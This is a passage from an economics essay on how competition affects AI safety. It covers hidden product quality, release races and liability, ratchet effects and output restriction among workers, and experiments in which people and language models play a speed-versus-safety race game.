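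Tsoy finds no backfiring. In that model, a standard for the final product raises safety unless the firms already exceed it, in which case it has no effect. Tsoy attributes the difference to the model of Laufer and colleagues, which has simpler costs, no competing firms and no detailed bargaining. The timing of the deal probably matters too. A developer with a fixed share of revenue can leave safety work to the specialist without losing any of that share. But if it negotiates its fee afterwards, firms left with more work will pay it less. The effect of a weak standard may therefore depend on the contracts between developers and their customers.

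### When buyers cannot see safety

In the models above, buyers know how safe a product is. In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof explained how trade in good products can collapse when buyers cannot tell them from bad ones. Suppose a unit of access costs 0.60 to supply without a safety measure and 0.65 with it. Buyers value the unsafe version at 0.61 and the safe one at 0.75, so the measure adds 0.14 in value for 0.05 in cost. If buyers cannot tell the two apart, they pay a price that reflects the average. Once fewer than about 29% of units are safe, that price is below 0.65, and a seller that uses the measure loses money on every sale. Even above that share, any seller can save 0.05 a unit by dropping the measure and still charge the same price.

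Repeat business can prevent this. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981), Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler argued that a seller will keep its promises if its price is far enough above cost that it has valuable future sales to lose. Say that a seller saves *g* per unit by cheating, that buyers discover this after *T* years and leave for good, and that the interest rate is *r*. Honesty pays if the seller's margin on an honest sale is at least

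*g* × ((1 + *r*)ᵀ − 1).

With *g* = 0.05 and *r* = 10%, the margin must be at least 0.005 if buyers find out after a year and 0.031 if they find out after five. A seller with a price of 1 and a cost of 0.65 has a margin of 0.35, which is enough to keep it honest even if buyers take nearly 22 years to find out. But if competition pushed the price down to 0.67, buyers would have to find out within about three and a half years. Strong price competition can therefore undermine safety that buyers want but cannot see.

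Carl Shapiro's *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983) adds the cost of building a reputation. Buyers doubt a new seller, so it must at first sell good products at the price of poor ones. The premium it earns later repays those early losses. A careful newcomer therefore needs enough money to survive until buyers trust its quality.

Reputation also works only if accidents are common enough for buyers to compare sellers. If a careless chatbot makes a serious mistake in 1 conversation in 100 and a careful one in 1 in 1,000, a business with 5,000 conversations will see about 50 mistakes from the careless chatbot and 5 from the careful one. Suppose instead that the careless developer has a 1% chance of a disaster each year and the careful one a 0.1% chance. After five years, the careless developer has a 95% chance of a clean record, compared with 99.5% for the careful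 one. Buyers would learn very little from either record, and after a large enough disaster there might be no future sales to lose.

Sellers can also offer proof before the sale. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed why even mediocre sellers might do so. Imagine four sellers whose products are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 to buyers. If all stay silent, buyers offer the average, 2.5. The best seller then proves its quality, and the average of the rest falls to 2. The second-best seller now gains by proving its quality, and then so does the third. Buyers correctly assume that the one silent seller is the worst.

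The process stops early if proof is expensive. If proof costs 0.6, the third seller would get 1.4 by proving its quality and 1.5 by staying silent like the worst seller. The process also fails if buyers don't notice when a seller stays silent, or if sellers can make claims that nobody can check. An outside inspector can help by grading every seller, as hygiene inspectors do for restaurants. But disclosure can only reveal what the developer or inspector knows, and they may not know how a new model will behave once millions of people use it.

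### When an early release still pays

In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study a risk that developers themselves don't fully understand. Two developers each choose whether to release a model now or test it privately first and perhaps release it later. Releasing an unsafe model causes a catastrophe, after which the developer pays a liability and withdraws the model. A developer that releases a safe model first keeps more than half the market after its rival arrives.

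Suppose each model has a 5% chance of being unsafe, liability is 20 times one period's profit from the whole market, and private tests detect every problem. Releasing now has an expected profit of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 20 = −0.05 in the first period, so the two developers would earn more in total by waiting. But if their risks are moderately correlated (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), there is a 93% chance that both models are safe and the first to release keeps its advantage.

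The outcome then depends on how much of the market the first mover keeps. Above about 55%, each developer releases early whatever the other does. Below about 53%, both wait. In between, each releases early only if it expects the other to, because two early developers share the first-period loss. Choi and colleagues attribute early release in this middle range to the fear of missing out. Developers that use similar methods are more likely to release early, because if one model is safe, the other probably is too, which makes the first mover's advantage matter more.

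Higher liability can discourage early release, but the right amount isn't always the full harm. If consumers gain 3 for every 1 of profit, a developer receives a quarter of the total benefit. A single developer then has the same incentives as society if it is liable for a quarter of the harm, and full liability would make it too cautious. In the example above, the correct liability for a catastrophe that does 80 of harm is 20. At that level, the two developers still race if the first mover keeps more than 55% of the market, because the liability corrects their joint incentives but doesn't remove the reward for being first.

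Competition can also delay releases. When private tests are poor and the two models are very similar, each developer may wait to learn from the other's release. Their combined profit can then be lower than if they released early. But if a catastrophe would do enough harm and the two periods matter about equally, waiting is still better for society.

Choi and colleagues leave out spending on safety, so delay is the only precaution in their model. Their main version also leaves out price competition. When they let competition reduce profits slightly, racing becomes more common in one range of risks. They suggest public support for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, to reduce the first mover's advantage. But in Tsoy's model, a downstream firm that uses an open-weight model loses the benefit of further safety work by a provider, so the product is generally less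 safe.

### Market features that shrink the penalty

In the first section's example, a developer that was the only one to adopt a safety measure lost 10 sales, each with a margin of 0.4, so its competitive penalty was 4. Some market features can reduce this penalty by keeping customers from leaving or by letting the developer charge more. The models suggest six such features, though each can fail to reduce it.

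1. The harm falls on the buyer or the seller. If the measure spares each buyer 0.12 in expected accident costs, buyers can pay the break-even premium of 0.10 and still gain. Liability can bring harm to outsiders into the same calculation. It doesn't matter much whether the developer or the downstream firm pays, because in Tsoy's model a developer passes its share of an existing liability on through higher fees. This fails when victims cannot sue or when the damage exceeds what the company can pay. A developer worth 100 that faces a 1% risk of causing 1,000 of harm expects to pay 1 rather than 10.

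2. Buyers can see safety before they buy. A careful developer can then charge for its work, and a careless one cannot pass itself off as careful. This works best for errors that a customer can measure in a trial. It fails for rare disasters and for tests that a developer can pass without being safer. Visibility also doesn't help if buyers have no reason to care about the harm.

3. Products differ, or customers find it hard to switch. If only 2 customers leave instead of 10, the penalty falls from 4 to 0.8. But customers who cannot easily leave a careful developer cannot easily leave a careless one either, which weakens the reward for safety that Tsoy describes. Switching costs also make it more valuable to win customers first. They therefore protect an established seller better than they protect developers competing for a new group of customers.

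4. Rivals bear the same cost and can pass it on. A rule, a common supplier or an insurer might impose the cost on everyone. With five firms and the values used earlier, Tsoy's demand equations imply that a shared rise of 0.04 in unit cost raises prices by 0.03. If only one firm's cost rises by 0.04, it can raise its price by only about 0.017, and it loses more than twice as many sales. Sharing fails if a foreign or open-weight rival escapes the cost. Buyers may also purchase less from everyone when prices rise, which hurts all the sellers but isn't a competitive penalty.

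5. Capacity is scarce. When rivals have little computing power to spare, they cannot serve every customer who wants to leave. If the rival in the example has room for only 2 more sales, the penalty is again 0.8, and a developer that releases its model late may still sell all it can supply. The protection lasts only until rivals add capacity, and customers may sign long contracts with them before the late model arrives. Scarcity also makes the computing power used for safety testing more expensive.

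6. Safety work also improves the product. Competition already encourages this kind of work, such as training a travel chatbot not to give false advice. The incentive fails where the precaution protects someone other than the customer. A safeguard that stops a stranger from using the same model to plan an attack does little for the travel agency, and the agency may prefer a rival's model if the safeguard sometimes blocks harmless requests.

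## The economics of holding back output under piece rates

Workers on piece rates sometimes limit their output together, although no rule requires it and no customer pays them extra for it. AI developers facing a shared hazard would gain if they could hold back together in the same way. Economists attribute the workers' behaviour to the ratchet effect, which gives even a worker acting alone a reason to limit output.

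### Why a fast worker hides his speed

Suppose a worker can make 10 or 14 units a day at a rate of 1 per unit, and the extra 4 units take effort that he values at 2. Working fast nets him 14 − 2 = 12, compared with 10 for working slowly, so on any single day he is better off working fast. But once his employer sees that he can make 14, the employer cuts the rate to about 0.71, so that 14 units earn only 10. He still makes 14, which nets him 10 − 2 = 8, because 10 units would now earn him only 7.1.

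Showing his speed therefore gains him 2 on the first day and loses him 2 on every later day. With one later day he breaks even, and with more than one he does better by holding back. If five days follow the first, he nets 52 by showing his speed and 60 by hiding it.

This calculation gives every day the same weight. If the worker values each day at a fraction *d* of the day before and expects the job to continue indefinitely, he does better by holding back when *d* is above one half. The fraction can also represent the chance that the job lasts another day, so a worker who will probably leave soon has little reason to hide his speed.

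Holding back output hurts the employer too. If each unit is worth 1.5 to the employer, it earns 5 a day from a worker who makes 10. If he made 14 at the old rate, the employer would earn 7 and he would net 12 instead of 10, so both would gain. But once the employer knows he can make 14, it can earn 11 by cutting the rate. Because the employer would gain 4 a day by breaking a promise to keep the old rate, the worker has no reason to believe it.

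### Promises that neither side can make

Weitzman (1979), in *The 'Ratchet Principle' and Performance Incentives*, analysed the problem for enterprises whose targets rise after a good result. The enterprise must weigh today's reward against higher targets later. Suppose it earns a bonus of 1 for each unit above its target, and each year the target moves 30% of the way towards actual output. An extra unit this year raises next year's target by 0.3, the following year's by 0.21, and so on. At an interest rate of 10%, the lost bonuses have a present value of 0.75, so the extra unit is worth only 0.25.

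In Weitzman's model, the planner follows a fixed rule for revising targets. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, thought it more realistic that planners set new terms after seeing what a firm has produced. In their model, only the firm knows whether it is able or less able. An able firm can hide its ability by producing as little as a less able one. It gives up some profit now but earns more later, because the planner offers better terms when it is surer that the firm is less able.

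An able firm that hides its ability by holding back output might gain 6 later if the planner learns nothing from low output, and 10 if the planner concludes from it that the firm is less able. Able firms then always hide if hiding costs less than 6 now, and never hide if it costs more than 10. If it costs 8, they hide just often enough for the gain to be 8 as well. If they all hid, the planner would learn nothing from low output, and hiding would bring only 6. If none hid, the planner would take low output as proof that a firm was less able, and hiding would bring 10.

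*The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1985) shows a stronger result, that when ability varies over a continuous range, no first-period scheme makes every firm reveal its ability.

A planner that could commit itself would always do at least as well as one that couldn't, according to Freixas and colleagues. They suggest several reasons planners rarely commit. A planner can rewrite its own rules, and a successor may not feel bound by them. Long-term plans are expensive to design, especially for many firms at once. The planner may also later learn something it would want to use.

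Edward Lazear argued in *Salaries and Piece Rates* (1986) that an employer could instead pay workers to reveal their speed, by offering a high rate at first to make up for the later cut. In the example with five later days, a worker who shows he can produce 14 gains 2 at once but loses 10 later, so a first-day bonus of slightly more than 8 would persuade him to do so.

The problem is that the worker can take the bonus and leave. Suppose the job may be hard, and only the worker knows whether it is. In a hard job he nets 8 a day by making 10 units and 6 by making 14, and he could also net 8 elsewhere. With a bonus of 8, he can force himself to make 14 on the first day, net 14, and leave for the other job when the employer cuts the rate. He nets 54 over the six days, compared with 48 if he works normally. High output therefore no longer shows that the job is easy, which is what the employer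 was paying to find out.

Gibbons (1987) proved in *Piece-Rate Incentive Schemes* that no pay scheme of any kind can stop a worker from restricting output if the firm cannot observe effort or the worker's private information, and neither side can commit to its future behaviour.

### One fast worker and his colleagues

A single rate often covers everyone on a job, so one fast worker can cause a cut for all of them. Suppose there are ten workers like the one in the example, and each worker who shows 14 on a given day adds 10 percentage points to the chance that management cuts the rate for good. A worker who speeds up for one day gains 2 immediately and has an expected loss of 0.1 × 2 × 5 = 1 over the five later days, so he does better to speed up. This also costs each of his nine colleagues an expected 1. If all ten speed up, the cut is certain, and each nets 52 over the six days instead of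 60.

This is a prisoner's dilemma of the same kind as the shared hazard. The group gains from restraint if more than one later day remains, but each worker holds back voluntarily only if more than ten remain. When between one and ten days remain, the group has to enforce restraint. With 100 workers, each of whom adds 1 percentage point to the chance of a cut, the upper limit of this range rises to 100 days.

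Workers can enforce restraint by making life unpleasant for a rate-buster, a colleague who exceeds the group's informal limit on output. In the ten-worker example, the penalty must be worth more than 1 if they always catch him, and more than 2 if they catch him only half the time. A smaller penalty is therefore enough when workers can see one another's output.

Some workers are harder to hold back. A worker on his last day loses nothing from a later cut, so the penalty has to exceed the 2 he gains by speeding up. An unusually quick worker might produce the extra 4 units with effort worth only 0.5. He gains 3.5 by speeding up and would lose 0.5 a day after a cut. If he had five days left after speeding up, his colleagues would need a penalty of more than 3.25 to restrain him.

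### Competition for jobs and competition for workers

*Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2010) examines how workers' restriction of output changes when the worker or the firm can go elsewhere. In its model, a worker pays a firm a fee to use its equipment and keeps what he produces. There are two periods, the second twice as long as the first. If an able worker reveals his ability, he earns 35 in the first period, but the firm then raises its fee and he earns 34 in the second, for a total of 69. If he hides his ability, he earns 22.5 and then 70, for a total of 92.5, so he hides it when there is no competition.

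If a second firm can bid for him, he can leave a firm that raises its fee, so both firms offer the low fee. He can then reveal his ability and earn 35 + 70 = 105, so hiding it no longer pays. Kanemoto and MacLeod (1992), in *The Ratchet Effect and the Market for Secondhand Workers*, had already shown that competition for experienced workers makes efficient piece-rate contracts possible. As Charness and colleagues explain, this works even if other firms never saw the worker's performance.

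Competition between workers also discourages them from hiding their ability. When two workers want one job, the firm may give the next contract to the other worker, and a worker who hid his ability has then lost 12.5 in the first period without any later gain. If revealing his ability would secure the next contract at the high fee, hiding it pays only if he still has at least a 66% chance of getting the contract at the low fee. Charness and colleagues found in a laboratory test that both kinds of competition greatly reduced output restriction.

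If a worker is hiding his own talent, outside offers protect him from rate cuts because another firm will pay for that talent. A rate cut will still hurt him if he is hiding how easy his employer's machine is to run, because that knowledge is worth little elsewhere. Kanemoto and MacLeod suggest that this may explain why piece rates are common in farm work and sales but less so in manufacturing.

The same distinction probably explains why Carmichael and Macleod (2000), in *Worker Cooperation and the Ratchet Effect*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They consider workers who know of new techniques that would increase output. They find that in a competitive environment, firms inevitably cut the rate and workers keep their ideas to themselves. A technique stays with the firm when its inventor leaves, and other workers can learn it, so outside offers do little to protect the inventor.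 They also find that some firms in less competitive situations can use piece rates to win their workers' cooperation.

### From workers to AI developers

None of these papers discusses AI developers, so applying the theory to the AI market is an inference. The closest thing to a piece rate is the price a developer charges per token or per task, and its output is the work its models do at that price. No employer sets the price, but a large customer may bargain for a cut when it learns that a developer's costs have fallen. Investors may also act like planners if they treat one year's growth as the target for the next.

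Most of the pressure, however, comes from rivals. Suppose two developers each earn 10 a quarter at their present pace. One then spends an extra 2 a quarter on faster releases and earns 14 until its rival catches up. From then on, buyers expect the better product from both, and each developer again earns 10 while still paying the extra 2. After the extra spending, the first developer is left with 12 at first and 8 afterwards, compared with 10 for holding back, just as the worker was. The developer that speeds up, whether by spending more or by skipping a safeguard, is the equivalent of the rate-buster.

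The outcome depends on how quickly the rival responds. Over eight quarters, the developer that speeds up loses overall if its rival catches up within three quarters, breaks even if the rival takes four, and gains if it takes five. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, too, a long enough delay before rivals can respond makes pacing unsustainable.

Restraint also fails if somebody else is sure to speed up. A developer that kept its old pace while its rival improved might lose half its customers and earn 5, less than the 8 it would net by catching up. Similarly, if a colleague causes a rate cut, a worker who stays at 10 units earns 7.1 instead of the 8 he would net at the faster pace. Developers competing for customers resemble workers competing for one job, and the theory suggests that restraint is least likely to last under such competition.

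When computing power is scarce, a developer loses less by holding back, because it can still sell everything it can supply. But scarcity also weakens one reason to hold back. As in a labour market where employers compete for workers, buyers bidding for capacity cannot easily force prices down, so a developer has less to fear from showing what its models can do.

The comparison is weaker in two other respects. First, a worker who makes 10 units instead of 14 saves effort, but a developer that withholds a finished model has already paid for most of it, so it gives up revenue and saves little. Second, a worker who holds back output is usually doing less work, whereas a developer may be racing in secret by using the withheld model to build the next one.

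Enforcement is also harder for AI developers. Workers at neighbouring benches can count one another's output, while developers can see a rival's releases and prices but not its unreleased models or how carefully it tests them. Their main way to punish a rate-buster is to speed up too, which increases the danger that restraint was meant to reduce. An agreement on other penalties might break competition law. New developers can enter the market without accepting the group's informal limits, much like a new employee who has no stake in the old rate.

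The most important difference is that workers hold back output to protect their own pay, whereas much of the gain from AI safety goes to people outside the industry. Suppose a precaution would prevent 100 units of harm, 5 to developers and 95 to everyone else. Developers that policed one another purely for profit would enforce the precaution if it cost them 4 units in total but abandon it if it cost 6, even though the harm prevented would far exceed the cost in either case.

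Output restriction is therefore a reasonable model for restraint among developers who share a hazard, though they are worse placed than workers to enforce it. It gives little reason to expect safety measures that mainly protect outsiders. A group of developers that could discipline its members might even hinder safety by discouraging anyone from showing how cheaply the industry could provide it.

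### When cheap safety leads to a stricter rule

A regulator is more like the employer in the piece-rate example than any customer is, because it sets one standard for everyone and can raise it after seeing what developers can achieve. In this case, the output a developer might hold back is safety.

Suppose a developer spends 5 to meet the present standard. It discovers how to meet a much stricter one for 8, although the regulator believes this would cost 20. If the developer reveals the method, the regulator adopts the stricter standard and the developer pays 3 more, so a developer with no rivals would do better to keep the method secret.

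Dennis Yao modelled this problem in 1988 for rules that push an industry to develop cleaner technology. Yao showed, according to Puller's *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (2006), that an industry that decides on its research jointly will invest too little if the regulator cannot commit to a standard and doesn't know how much the industry could achieve. Puller adds that analysts have accused car makers of slowing their emissions research in the 1970s to delay American regulators.

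Rivalry can reverse the incentive. If the developer's rival would have to spend 20 to meet the stricter standard, it might raise its prices or restrict its service and lose customers. At a margin of 0.4 per sale, the developer gains from the stricter rule once it wins eight of those customers, because 8 × 0.4 = 3.2 is more than the extra 3 it pays. The developer then has a reason to publicise its method and lobby for the rule.

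Puller's own model includes both incentives. A regulator announces a standard, firms do research to lower the cost of meeting it, the regulator may revise the standard, and the firms then compete for customers. Puller compares a regulator that must keep its original standard with one that can change it:

| Market | Regulator's position | Amount of research | Pollution removed per unit | Share of the possible gain to society |
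|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | Must keep the standard | 0.12 | 90% | 98% |
| One firm | Can revise the standard | 0 | 77% | 83% |
| Two firms | Must keep the standard | 0.10 | 98% | 100% |
| Two firms | Can revise the standard | 0.08 | 97% | 99% |

A monopolist facing a regulator that can revise the standard does no research, because any progress would bring a stricter rule. With two firms, neither can safely hold back, because the other could do more research and use the resulting standard against it. A single developer therefore bears the full loss from this regulatory ratchet and competition nearly removes it, so the loss is not a competitive penalty.

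This protection depends on keeping the method from rivals. In the example, if the rival could copy it and also comply for 8, no customers would move, and the developer would again be 3 worse off for revealing it. In Puller's two-firm model, research falls from 0.08 to 0.04 when 40% of each firm's progress passes to its rival, and to zero when 80% does. Developers often help outsiders by publishing their safety methods, but publishing also reduces the advantage those methods give them over rivals. A precaution that requires scarce staff or computing power would keep more of its competitive value, because rivals could not adopt it just by reading about it.

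Unocal, an American oil company, shows how valuable such an advantage can be. In June 1991 it presented research to California's air regulator indicating that refiners could make cleaner petrol fairly cheaply. That November the regulator adopted standards that overlapped with a patent Unocal had already applied for. Unocal announced in January 1995 that it would collect royalties, and courts later awarded it 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners that infringed the patent. The Federal Trade Commission accused it of hiding its plans from the regulator. Unocal's research did support a cleaner standard, but much of its advantage came from the patent, so the case is weaker evidence about firms that are merely better at compliance.

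The result may not hold when firms have different compliance costs. If the gap is moderate, the firm with lower costs may do more research when the regulator can revise the standard than when it cannot. In part of that range, its research leads to a standard so strict that the other firm leaves the market. If the gap is very large, the regulator prefers not to regulate. A leading AI developer might therefore support a strict safety rule partly because smaller rivals could not afford it. The rule could still reduce harm, and in some of the race models danger falls when there are fewer firms, but customers would have less choice. Puller warns that these results are sensitive to the chosen equations and values, and does not claim that they hold for every industry.

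A regulator could remove the ratchet by promising not to tighten a standard for some years. The obstacles that Freixas and colleagues describe would remain, since a later government might break the promise and new information might show that the old standard was a poor one. Bhaskar, in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*, considers a related difficulty with new equipment, where the firm and its workers must learn the right work standard from experience. Adjusting the standard as they learn makes sense, but expecting an adjustment weakens the incentive to work hard in the meantime. AI regulators face a similar choice. A standard fixed for five years would protect a developer that showed safety to be cheap, but it would also stay in force if new models turned out to be more dangerous than expected.

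Regulators could instead reward developers for revealing what they can do. Freixas and colleagues find that, under fairly ordinary assumptions about costs, a planner should pay at least as much for extra output at the start of a long relationship as it would in a one-off deal, and often more, because a higher reward means a firm loses more by hiding its ability. A government might apply this to AI by giving its own contracts to the developer that first demonstrates a stronger safeguard. In the example, revealing the method costs the developer 3, so contracts worth slightly more than 3 in profit would be enough, even if every rival could copy the method the next day.

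## Workplace studies and experiments on output restriction

In theory, workers can hold back output together if they can see what each of them produces and punish anyone who exceeds the limit. Observers in factories and economists on a fruit farm found groups that did so, and laboratory experiments suggest that competition can stop them. Researchers have also had people and AI models play a technology race in which they make a choice about safety. They have not yet compared the race with the same task without a rival, so the results don't show how much rivalry increased risk-taking.

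### Limits on the shop floor

*Restriction of output among unorganized workers* (Mathewson, 1931) describes American workers who limited their output without a union to organise them. Mathewson collected cases rather than sampling workplaces, so the book shows that informal groups could restrict output but not how often they did.

The best-known case is the bank wiring room at Western Electric's Hawthorne works near Chicago. From November 1931 to May 1932, an observer sat with 14 men who wired, soldered and inspected switching equipment for telephone exchanges. Each man's pay depended partly on what the whole group produced, so he had a reason to urge the others on. Fritz Roethlisberger and William Dickson reported in *Management and the Worker* (1939) that the men instead regarded two finished units as a proper day's work. That meant 6,000 to 6,600 connections, depending on the equipment,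 below the company's target of 7,312.

The men mocked colleagues who worked too fast and sometimes punched them on the upper arm, which they called "binging". They also disapproved of anyone who did too little, because he was living off the others' work. Some adjusted the figures they reported to make their output look steady from day to day.

The men said that higher output would bring a rate cut or layoffs, but Roethlisberger and Dickson noted that none of them had experienced either. They concluded that the limit mainly protected the group from interference by management. A simpler explanation is that Western Electric was short of orders during the Depression, which gave the men good reason to make the work last. A study of one room, with no comparison group, cannot show which explanation is right.

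The sociologist Donald Roy saw the same behaviour when jobs were plentiful. He worked as a drill operator in a machine shop for most of a year in 1944 and 1945, kept a record of his own earnings, and published the results in 1952 as *Quota Restriction and Goldbricking in a Machine Shop*. The shop guaranteed 85 cents an hour and paid by the piece above that. On jobs with good piece rates, operators idled once they had earned about $10 for an eight-hour day, or $1.25 an hour. They expected the company to retime the job and cut the rate if anyone turned in more.

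Roy also worked slowly on badly priced jobs, but there he did so because extra effort earned him nothing. If his best effort would have earned 80 cents an hour, he received 85 cents whether he produced 80 cents' worth or 40. His hourly earnings therefore clustered around $1.25 and well below 85 cents, and the ratchet effect explains only the cluster around $1.25. Similarly, an AI developer that releases a model late may be restraining itself, or it may expect too little revenue to justify hurrying.

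Operators who could easily find other work should have had less to fear from a rate cut, yet they still restricted their output. Kanemoto and MacLeod's distinction between talent and knowledge of a particular job may explain this. The operators were hiding that some jobs in this shop were overpriced, and no other employer would pay them for knowing it.

### Fruit pickers who could see one another

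A change in pay on a fruit farm provides stronger evidence, because economists could compare the same kind of work under two schemes. Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2005), in *Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives*, used the farm's personnel records. At first, a picker's pay depended on how much she picked relative to the others in her field. The farm then switched to an ordinary piece rate, so one picker's speed no longer affected anyone else's pay.

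Suppose ten pickers share 50 an hour in proportion to what they pick, and each picks 5 kilos. Each earns 5. If one of them speeds up to 6 kilos, she earns 5.88 and the other nine earn 4.90 each. Her gain of 0.88 equals their combined loss. If all ten speed up to 6 kilos, each still earns 5 despite working harder. This happens without an employer later cutting the rate, so the scheme resembles developers competing for a fixed number of customers more closely than the ratchet does.

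Bandiera and colleagues found that the average picker's productivity was at least 50% higher under piece rates than under relative pay. Under relative pay, pickers held back partly to avoid lowering one another's pay, especially when they worked beside friends. Under piece rates, relationships among pickers did not affect productivity.

The pickers held back only where they could monitor one another. The comparison was possible because some of the farm's fruit grew on plants tall enough to hide a picker from her neighbours. A picker who cared only about her friends' pay would have held back behind tall plants too, so Bandiera and colleagues rule out pure altruism. The pattern fits a fear of retaliation, or a willingness to hold back only as long as others do.

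Other things may have changed on the farm between the two schemes, such as the ripeness of the fruit or the pickers' experience. But farm-wide changes like these would not easily explain why friendship mattered under only one scheme, or why it mattered whether pickers could see one another.

In *Social Incentives in the Workplace* (2009), the same economists report that a worker produced more beside friends who were abler than she was and less beside friends who were less able, even when pay gave her no reason to. These two effects could cancel out in an average, which would reconcile them with the economists' earlier, seemingly contradictory result for piece rates. The finding also suggests that some of what looks like strategic restraint is people keeping pace with their friends.

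### Competition and restraint in the laboratory

In a laboratory, the experimenter can assign each participant's ability and see who hides it, whereas nobody knows exactly how much a worker on a farm or in a factory could have produced.

Cooper, Kagel and colleagues (1999), in *Gaming against managers in incentive systems*, had Chinese students and managers play the roles of firms and planners. As in the model by Freixas and colleagues, an able firm could hide its ability by producing little, and theory predicted that able firms would learn to do so. Participants moved towards this outcome, but slowly and incompletely. Raising the money at stake fivefold made them hide their ability more often at the start.

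The managers, who had dealt with real planners, played more strategically when the instructions described the game as one between planners and managers. The description made little difference to students. Experienced people may therefore recognise a familiar incentive that they would miss in an abstract game. A study that uses only students and small payments could understate how quickly companies respond to the same incentive.

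In a laboratory experiment by Charness and colleagues, competition for jobs and competition for workers each nearly eliminated output restriction. This is the clearest evidence that competition from outsiders weakens restraint. However, the experiment studied individual workers hiding their ability from an employer, with no group that could punish a worker for producing too much. Competition might weaken restraint less where a group can punish such workers.

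Participants in those two experiments chose numbers that stood for output. In *Testing for the Ratchet Effect* (2016), Eric Cardella and Briggs Depew gave people real work instead. They found strong evidence of output restriction when a worker's later pay depended on his own earlier output, and less when it depended on the output of a group. The second result fits the earlier calculation, in which ten workers often had to enforce restraint on one another.

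### People playing an AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, directly tested the choice between speed and safety. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the decisions of 338. Each participant played one of two companies in a race of at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

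In every round, both players simultaneously chose "safe" or "unsafe". A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step, and an unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps. If both chose safe, each earned 1 unit of money, and if both chose unsafe, each earned 2. When they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The player who was ahead at the end won another 100 units, and if they tied, each won 50.

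A winner who had chosen unsafe in any round could lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. A winner who chose unsafe in a third of the rounds under the 60% maximum would face a 20% risk. A losing player faced no such risk and kept the money from each round.

In a nine-round race, each player earns 59 if both choose safe throughout. If one player makes a single unsafe choice, that player wins outright and, even under the 90% maximum, has only a 10% chance of losing the winnings. The player who stayed safe earns 8.6. The competitive penalty is therefore 50.4, or about £1 at the experiment's exchange rate.

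The table compares the payoffs with what people did. The predictions come from a model by Fernández Domingos and Han in which players copy strategies that earn more. The model is set so that players respond strongly to earnings.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Payoff if both always choose safe | Payoff if both always choose unsafe | Unsafe choices predicted | Unsafe choices observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
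| 10% | 59 | 61 | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 2% | 56% |

Under the 90% maximum, two players who always chose unsafe could expect to earn about an eighth of what two safe players earned. People still chose unsafe more than half the time. The model comes close to the data only when its players barely respond to differences in earnings, so it is a weak explanation of people's choices.

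Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose unsafe less often under the 90% maximum than under the 60% maximum, and that taste for risk would affect how often they did so. Neither prediction held. Participants in the 10% version, which the researchers added afterwards, chose unsafe more often, but 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version. The difference between the versions was no longer statistically significant in an analysis of the later rounds that controlled for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk.

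Fernández Domingos and Han drew their main conclusions from analyses they had not planned. The odds that a player chose the unsafe option were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. For someone who would otherwise choose it half the time, that raises the probability to about 70%. But some pairs may have been more reckless than others throughout. When they allowed for this in another analysis, the estimated effect was less than half as large as in the closest equivalent analysis, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.057).

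The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe choices is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe, the one who was behind was more likely to choose unsafe, but this result was significant only when the analysis also included each player's first move. After a player had chosen unsafe, the estimates instead suggest that being further ahead made a repeat more likely. The finding that players copy their rivals is therefore better supported, though neither finding establishes a cause.

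The experiment also does not show that competition made people less safe, because every participant had a rival. A version in which people developed a technology alone, for a similar expected reward, would help separate the effect of rivalry from the attraction of higher pay in each round. The setback hurt only the player who caused it, so the experiment had no externality or shared hazard. Players also could not negotiate or inspect each other, and they could punish a cheat only by choosing the unsafe option themselves.

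### Language models playing the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same two-player race. In the first five rounds, the models' share of unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. The share was 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 56% for people.

The averages don't show how differently the models played. Claude Opus 5 chose unsafe almost every time under the 10% maximum and almost never under the 90% maximum, which is close to the play that would maximise the two players' combined earnings. Claude Sonnet 5's choices depended more on its rival's last move, as people's did. Both Claude models and GPT-5-nano mostly used two or three of the eleven patterns of play that Pham and colleagues identified, whereas people used all eleven. GPT-5.4-nano was more erratic,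 and about half of its games fitted none of the patterns.

When the prompt described the company's executive as risk-seeking instead of cautious, the models' unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, however, measured taste for risk had almost no relation to how they played. A company that let such a model plan its releases might therefore get hasty or cautious plans depending on one sentence in the prompt.

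The models may not have understood the race. When Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. In another test, changing the story around the same game shifted its choices by up to 34 percentage points. The models' choices are better evidence of how they respond to these prompts than of how they would weigh safety against profit.

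Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano chose unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. These results don't test the race models' prediction that more competitors bring more danger, because adding players also changed the rewards. When everyone chose safe, each player earned 1 per round in a two-player race but lost 0.2 per round in a five-player race.

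### From people to companies

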